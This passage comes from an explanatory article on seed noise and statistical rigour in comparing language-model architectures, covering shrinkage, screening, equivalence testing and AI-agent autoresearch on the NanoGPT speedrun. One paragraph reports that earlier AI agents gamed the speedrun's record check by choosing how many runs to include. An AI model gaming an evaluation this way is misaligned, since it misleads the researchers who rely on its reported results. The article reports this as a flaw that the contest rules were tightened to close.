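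However, the stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tested did not produce better final instructions than keeping whichever instructions scored higher. Their noise came from the choice of questions rather than the training seed, so the result may not apply to architectures. But it suggests that strict rules do more to keep reported gains accurate than to improve the final product. They are easier to justify in architecture research, where a useless component can slow every later model.

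### Discarding a useful design

A researcher who drops every change without a significant gain will often discard changes that help. If a change is worth half a point and the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, an experiment with five runs of each design has a power of about 12%, so the researcher would discard the change about 88% of the time. Researchers working at academic scale could have discarded Canon layers for this reason.

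The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a loss of 3.28 nats as fast as possible, provides more examples. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts by AI agents at a version of the contest that limits them mainly to changing the optimizer and training settings. The weaker agents abandoned families of ideas after one seed, blamed ideas for failures caused by their own coding errors, and discarded gains too small to set a record on their own. The stronger agents kept weak results and returned to them. Claude Opus 5 set a record by retuning a setting after other parts of its recipe had changed.

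An unresolved change belongs on a list of ideas to retest, recorded with its measured gap and standard error. It does not have to go into the design before the retest.

### Shrinking the measured gain

A better estimate of the true gain combines the measurement with what researchers already know about similar changes. Suppose the true gains of such changes average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which statisticians call the prior spread. Its square is the prior variance. If gains and noise both follow bell curves, then

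expected true gain = measured gain × prior variance / (prior variance + squared standard error)

With one run of each design and a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the squared standard error is 2. A measured gain of 1 point shrinks to 0.25/(0.25 + 2), or 0.11 points. The remaining uncertainty has a variance of

prior variance × squared standard error / (prior variance + squared standard error)

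This is 0.22 here, a standard deviation of 0.47 points, so the new design has a 59% chance of being better. More runs with the same measured gain would make it more convincing:

| Runs of each design | Expected true gain (points) | Chance that the new design is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 59% |
| 3 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.56 | 95% |

The prior spread is a judgement, but it can be informed by estimating the true spread between past designs, as when choosing benchmarks. Doubling the prior spread to 1 point changes the first row to 0.33 points and 66%, so trying several values is sensible.

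The average may also be below zero, since many changes make a good baseline worse. In that case the measured gain has to exceed a threshold before adoption is worthwhile:

threshold = average harm × squared standard error / prior variance

If changes of this kind lower the score by 0.2 points on average, the threshold is 1.6 points with one run of each design and 0.16 points with ten runs of each.

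The same reasoning applies to the best of many variants. If 20 variants have a true spread of 0.5 points and one run each, the best will score about 2.1 points above their average, but its true advantage will be only 0.42 points. Multiplying the 2.1 by 0.25/(0.25 + 1) gives this smaller figure, provided that the prior spread describes all the variants tried and not only the successful ones. Hu and Tang tested this kind of calculation on the first changes that their models accepted. With 16 questions, it predicted that the measured gains would be 9.0 points too high on average, and they were 9.1 points too high. In individual settings the prediction was off by several points, so the calculation is more reliable across many decisions than for a single one.

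### Choosing what to do

| Choice | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Keep the simpler design | The expected gain does not justify the extra code, tuning or risk |
| Train more seeds | The decision affects expensive later models, and an affordable number of runs could change it |
| Change the test | The current benchmark hardly responds to the skill that the design should improve |
| Choose the faster or smaller design | Its savings are clear, and the experiment has ruled out a serious loss of quality |
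| Test for equivalence | The researcher wants to claim that the designs perform equally well |

Keeping the simpler design is the best default. Hu and colleagues compared weight matrices whose rows had a fixed length with versions that also forced the rows in each group of eight to be at right angles to each other. The extra constraint raised the average loss by about 0.001 nats, so it had no benefit to justify its complexity. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes AI agents whose serious candidates nearly all scored within noise of the baseline. In one run, the system made the agent keep searching after it tried to stop, and the final answer was still the baseline.

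Whether to buy more runs depends on what the researcher will do with the result. In the single-run example, adopting the new design immediately has an expected gain of 0.11 points. Running each design nine more times first would let the researcher drop the new design if its lead disappeared, which raises the expected gain to about 0.20 points. Those 18 runs would cost about $31,000 at academic scale and add 0.09 points on average. This is poor value for one small model but may be worthwhile for a laboratory that will build all its later models on the winner.

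When one design is much faster, the researcher only has to show that its score isn't worse than the other's by more than an acceptable margin. This takes a single one-sided test. With a standard deviation of 1 point, a margin of 1 point and two designs that are truly equal, about 13 runs of each give an 80% chance of showing this.

Claiming that two designs are equivalent requires testing that the gap is within the margin in both directions. At the 5% level, both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin. In the same example, this takes about 18 runs of each design if the true gap is zero. If the true gap is half the margin, it takes about 50, because the interval tends to be closer to one edge and must be narrower to fit.

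It helps to express the margin as an amount of extra training. In long runs by Hu and colleagues, a loss gap of 0.0024 nats was equivalent to about 5% more training steps. A developer who would accept 5% more training for a simpler model could use that gap as the margin in a similar experiment.

### Screening many variants

A researcher with many ideas can use the first runs to decide which ones deserve more. The table continues the example of 20 variants whose true gains average zero with a spread of 0.5 points:

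| Plan | Runs of variants | Average true gain of the chosen variant (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each | 20 | 0.42 |
| Two runs of each | 40 | 0.54 |
| One run of each, then four more of the best five | 40 | 0.64 |

The last two plans take the same compute, but the third doesn't use a second run on variants that did badly the first time.

The baseline needs more runs than any one variant because every comparison depends on it. If 20 variants are compared with a single baseline run that scored a point too low, all 20 will look a point better than they are. For a fixed total number of runs, comparisons with K variants are most precise when the baseline gets about √K times as many runs as each variant. With 20 variants and one run of each, that is four or five baseline runs.

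djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes this kind of screening in the speedrun. One run was enough to eliminate about a third of the ideas, which failed to train, slowed the model or clearly raised the loss. The others usually got eight runs. The loss had a standard deviation of about 0.0014 nats between seeds, and the team treated effects smaller than that as undetectable. With eight runs of each version, the smallest difference they could detect with 80% power was about 0.0021 nats, so they probably missed some slightly larger effects as well.

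Early stopping saves compute during screening but can reject designs that would have done well in a full run. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the Codex agent sometimes ended runs before the learning rate had finished falling, when rankings could still change. Using short runs only to remove clear failures is safer, as is giving each variant a learning-rate schedule that finishes within the shorter run.

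As with tuning, the researcher should select a variant with one set of runs and measure its gain with another. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) argues for the same separation in automated research, with a score that takes little compute to guide the search and a protected test to confirm the result. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) measures seed noise before it accepts any improvement. It then retrains its best candidate with new seeds and reports the new average instead of the original best score. If a second round compares several finalists, the researcher should retrain the winner with another set of new seeds, because it was again chosen for having the highest score.

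### The Three-Phase Transformer

The Three-Phase Transformer divides each token's representation into N equal parts and rotates each part by a different angle. The name refers to the version with N = 3, while N = 1 leaves the representation undivided. In a comparison at 123 million parameters with seed 42, N = 3 had a perplexity 0.10 lower than N = 1 and was ahead at all 30 checkpoints. N = 1 had done better in smaller models, so dividing the representation appeared to become useful as models grow.

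*Three-Phase Transformer* then repeated the comparison with two more seeds:

| Seed | Perplexity, N = 3 | Perplexity, N = 1 | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 16.06 | 16.17 | N = 3 by 0.10 |
| 1 | 16.24 | 16.11 | N = 1 by 0.13 |
| 100 | 16.21 | 16.01 | N = 1 by 0.21 |

On average, N = 1 was better by 0.08, with a standard error of 0.09. Seed 42 produced the best of the three runs for N = 3 and the worst for N = 1. This is not unusual, because with two equal designs and three seeds, a given seed will be best for one design and worst for the other 22% of the time.

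The paper withdraws the claim that N = 3 is best at this size and calls the two versions statistically indistinguishable. That is a good correction, but it does not show that the two perform equally well. The 90% interval for the gap runs from 0.19 in favour of N = 3 to 0.35 in favour of N = 1, so the experiment could support equivalence only with a margin wider than 0.35. Since N = 1 trained about 7% faster, it is the sensible choice until someone runs more seeds.

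The paper's main claim, that the design lowers perplexity by 7.2% compared with a standard Transformer, rests on a single baseline run with a perplexity of 17.31. Using the three-seed average for N = 3 reduces the gap from 1.25 to 1.14. If the baseline is about as noisy as the new design, this gap is still around 11 standard errors, so seed variation is unlikely to explain it. A more serious concern is that the baseline multiplies its token representations by a constant and the new design does not. In the smaller models, removing this multiplier and a learned scale together improved perplexity by 3%, so some of the 7.2% may have the same cause.

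*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, networks that researchers use to separate a language model's internal activity into simpler features. Chanin trained four variants with three seeds each and scored them on 34 measures. On nine of these, the best variant was different for each seed. If the four variants were equally good, this would happen 38% of the time on any one measure. Only seven measures distinguished the variants more clearly than chance would, so a researcher who used only one seed could have named a winner on the other 27 with little evidence.

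Training each design with three seeds can reveal many unreliable rankings, but it is rarely enough to determine which design is better. With three runs per design, the smallest detectable difference is about 3.1 standard deviations.

### Random search and AI agents

Researchers in neural architecture search, which automates the design of networks, have faced this problem for years. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that it sometimes took several runs of the same code to reproduce a published result, which suggests that the original run had been lucky. It recommends running every method with several seeds and reporting the average and the spread.

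In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested a simple alternative to these methods, choosing designs at random and stopping training early for the poor ones. On two standard tests, one with text and one with images, this did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method. Much of the success of such methods may therefore have come from the set of designs they searched rather than how they searched it.

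Random search also controls for luck. The best of 100 random designs and the best of 100 carefully chosen ones both benefit from selection, so comparing them cancels much of the bias. When an agent tries 100 changes to one design, a researcher can compare the agent's best score with the best of 100 baseline runs, which will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the baseline average. Most groups can't do that many runs, but they can use 2.5 standard deviations as a rough threshold.

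AI agents have made such searches common. *Rehearse* (2026) describes the basic "autoresearch" loop, in which an agent proposes a change, trains a model and keeps the change if the score improves. Andrej Karpathy popularized the method with a project of the same name. According to Fortune (2026), critics said it rediscovered part of older automated methods, and Karpathy replied that neural architecture search had been much less powerful. Agents that read papers may well propose better changes than random search, but the measurements are just as noisy. In a Hacker News thread that simonpure started, a commenter noticed that the last "kept improvement" in Karpathy's published results was a change of the random seed from 42 to 137.

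Agents now search for designs as well as settings. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) applies teams of agents to linear models. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model proposes a starting design and a conventional search refines it. On all but one of the completed tasks, the search got better results from the language model's design than from a published one, which is evidence that the proposal itself helped.

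To limit the effect of luck, the NanoGPT speedrun rules in *modded nanogpt* require each record submission to include enough runs to show, with a p-value below 0.01, that its average loss is no higher than 3.28. Because this target is fixed, a lucky record does not make it harder for the next submission to qualify. The *record submissions* guide for Parameter Golf, a similar contest from OpenAI, requires both a p-value below 0.01 and an improvement of at least 0.005 nats.

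A p-value supports only the comparison that produced it. djdumpling reports a p-value of 0.0014 beside a gain of 0.00076 nats over the previous record. That p-value is consistent with a test against the target loss of 3.28. The gain over the old version is only 1.3 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.2. But the new version trained for 30 fewer steps, and when the old version was also trained for the shorter time, its loss was 0.0045 nats higher than the new version's, a gap of about ten standard errors. This comparison at equal steps shows that the change helped, which the 0.00076-nat gain alone does not show.

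Prime Intellect tightened the test for its agents because earlier agents had exploited being able to choose how many runs to include. Each record needed exactly eight runs on seeds that the agent could not change, and their average loss had to be below 3.27859. A recipe whose true loss is 3.28 would pass about once in a thousand attempts. An agent that made 100 independent attempts with such recipes would still have about a 10% chance of a false record.

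In about 60 runs, the agents measured the noise instead of relying on the figure in their instructions, and these runs were concentrated among the best results. In 42 runs, the agent also found that repeating a recipe with the same seed changed the loss much less than using a new seed. Several agents then compared recipes on a shared seed to detect smaller differences. This works only if the change to the recipe disturbs training very little, so it is unlikely to help when comparing two different architectures.

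The experiments also show how to remove useless components that have already been added. In May, Prime Intellect found that its agents kept adding components and rarely removed any. When it had one agent test the recipe with each component removed in turn and retune some settings, the record improved by about 20 steps. By August, the strongest agents were doing this without a reminder after every addition. Such tests need repeated runs too, since noise can make a useful component look harmful.

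### Reading a claim based on one run per design

A reader can apply the shrinkage formula to a published table, using a range of plausible values for the noise. On an average of nine benchmarks, Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 1.04 points more than Gated DeltaNet, with one run of each. With a prior spread of 0.5 points, the result depends on how much that average varies between seeds:

| Assumed standard deviation between runs (points) | Expected true gain (points) | Chance that the new design is better |
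|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 80% |
| 1.0 | 0.12 | 60% |

The new design is probably better in every row, but its true gain is probably smaller than the published one. Repeated runs of the baseline would show which row applies. The design also beats two other linear models in the larger hybrids, which makes a real advantage more likely but doesn't measure the gain over Gated DeltaNet.

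The formula accounts for noise but not for a poorly tuned baseline. It also assumes that the reader's prior describes all the variants the researchers tried, and they seldom report how many there were. A reader who plans to use the design should therefore repeat the comparison with new seeds and a well-tuned baseline.

### What a comparison should report

- The number of runs of each design, and whether the starting parameters, data order and hyperparameters changed between them
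- The score of every run, including failed runs, and question-level results where possible
- The gap between the designs with its confidence interval, and which kinds of noise the interval covers
- The smallest difference that the experiment could detect
- How many variants and settings the researcher tried for each design, including those dropped
- Whether the final runs used new seeds that played no part in choosing the design or its settings
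- The parameters, memory, training tokens and training time of each design
- The conclusion on each main measure: better, worse, equivalent within a margin set in advance, or unresolved
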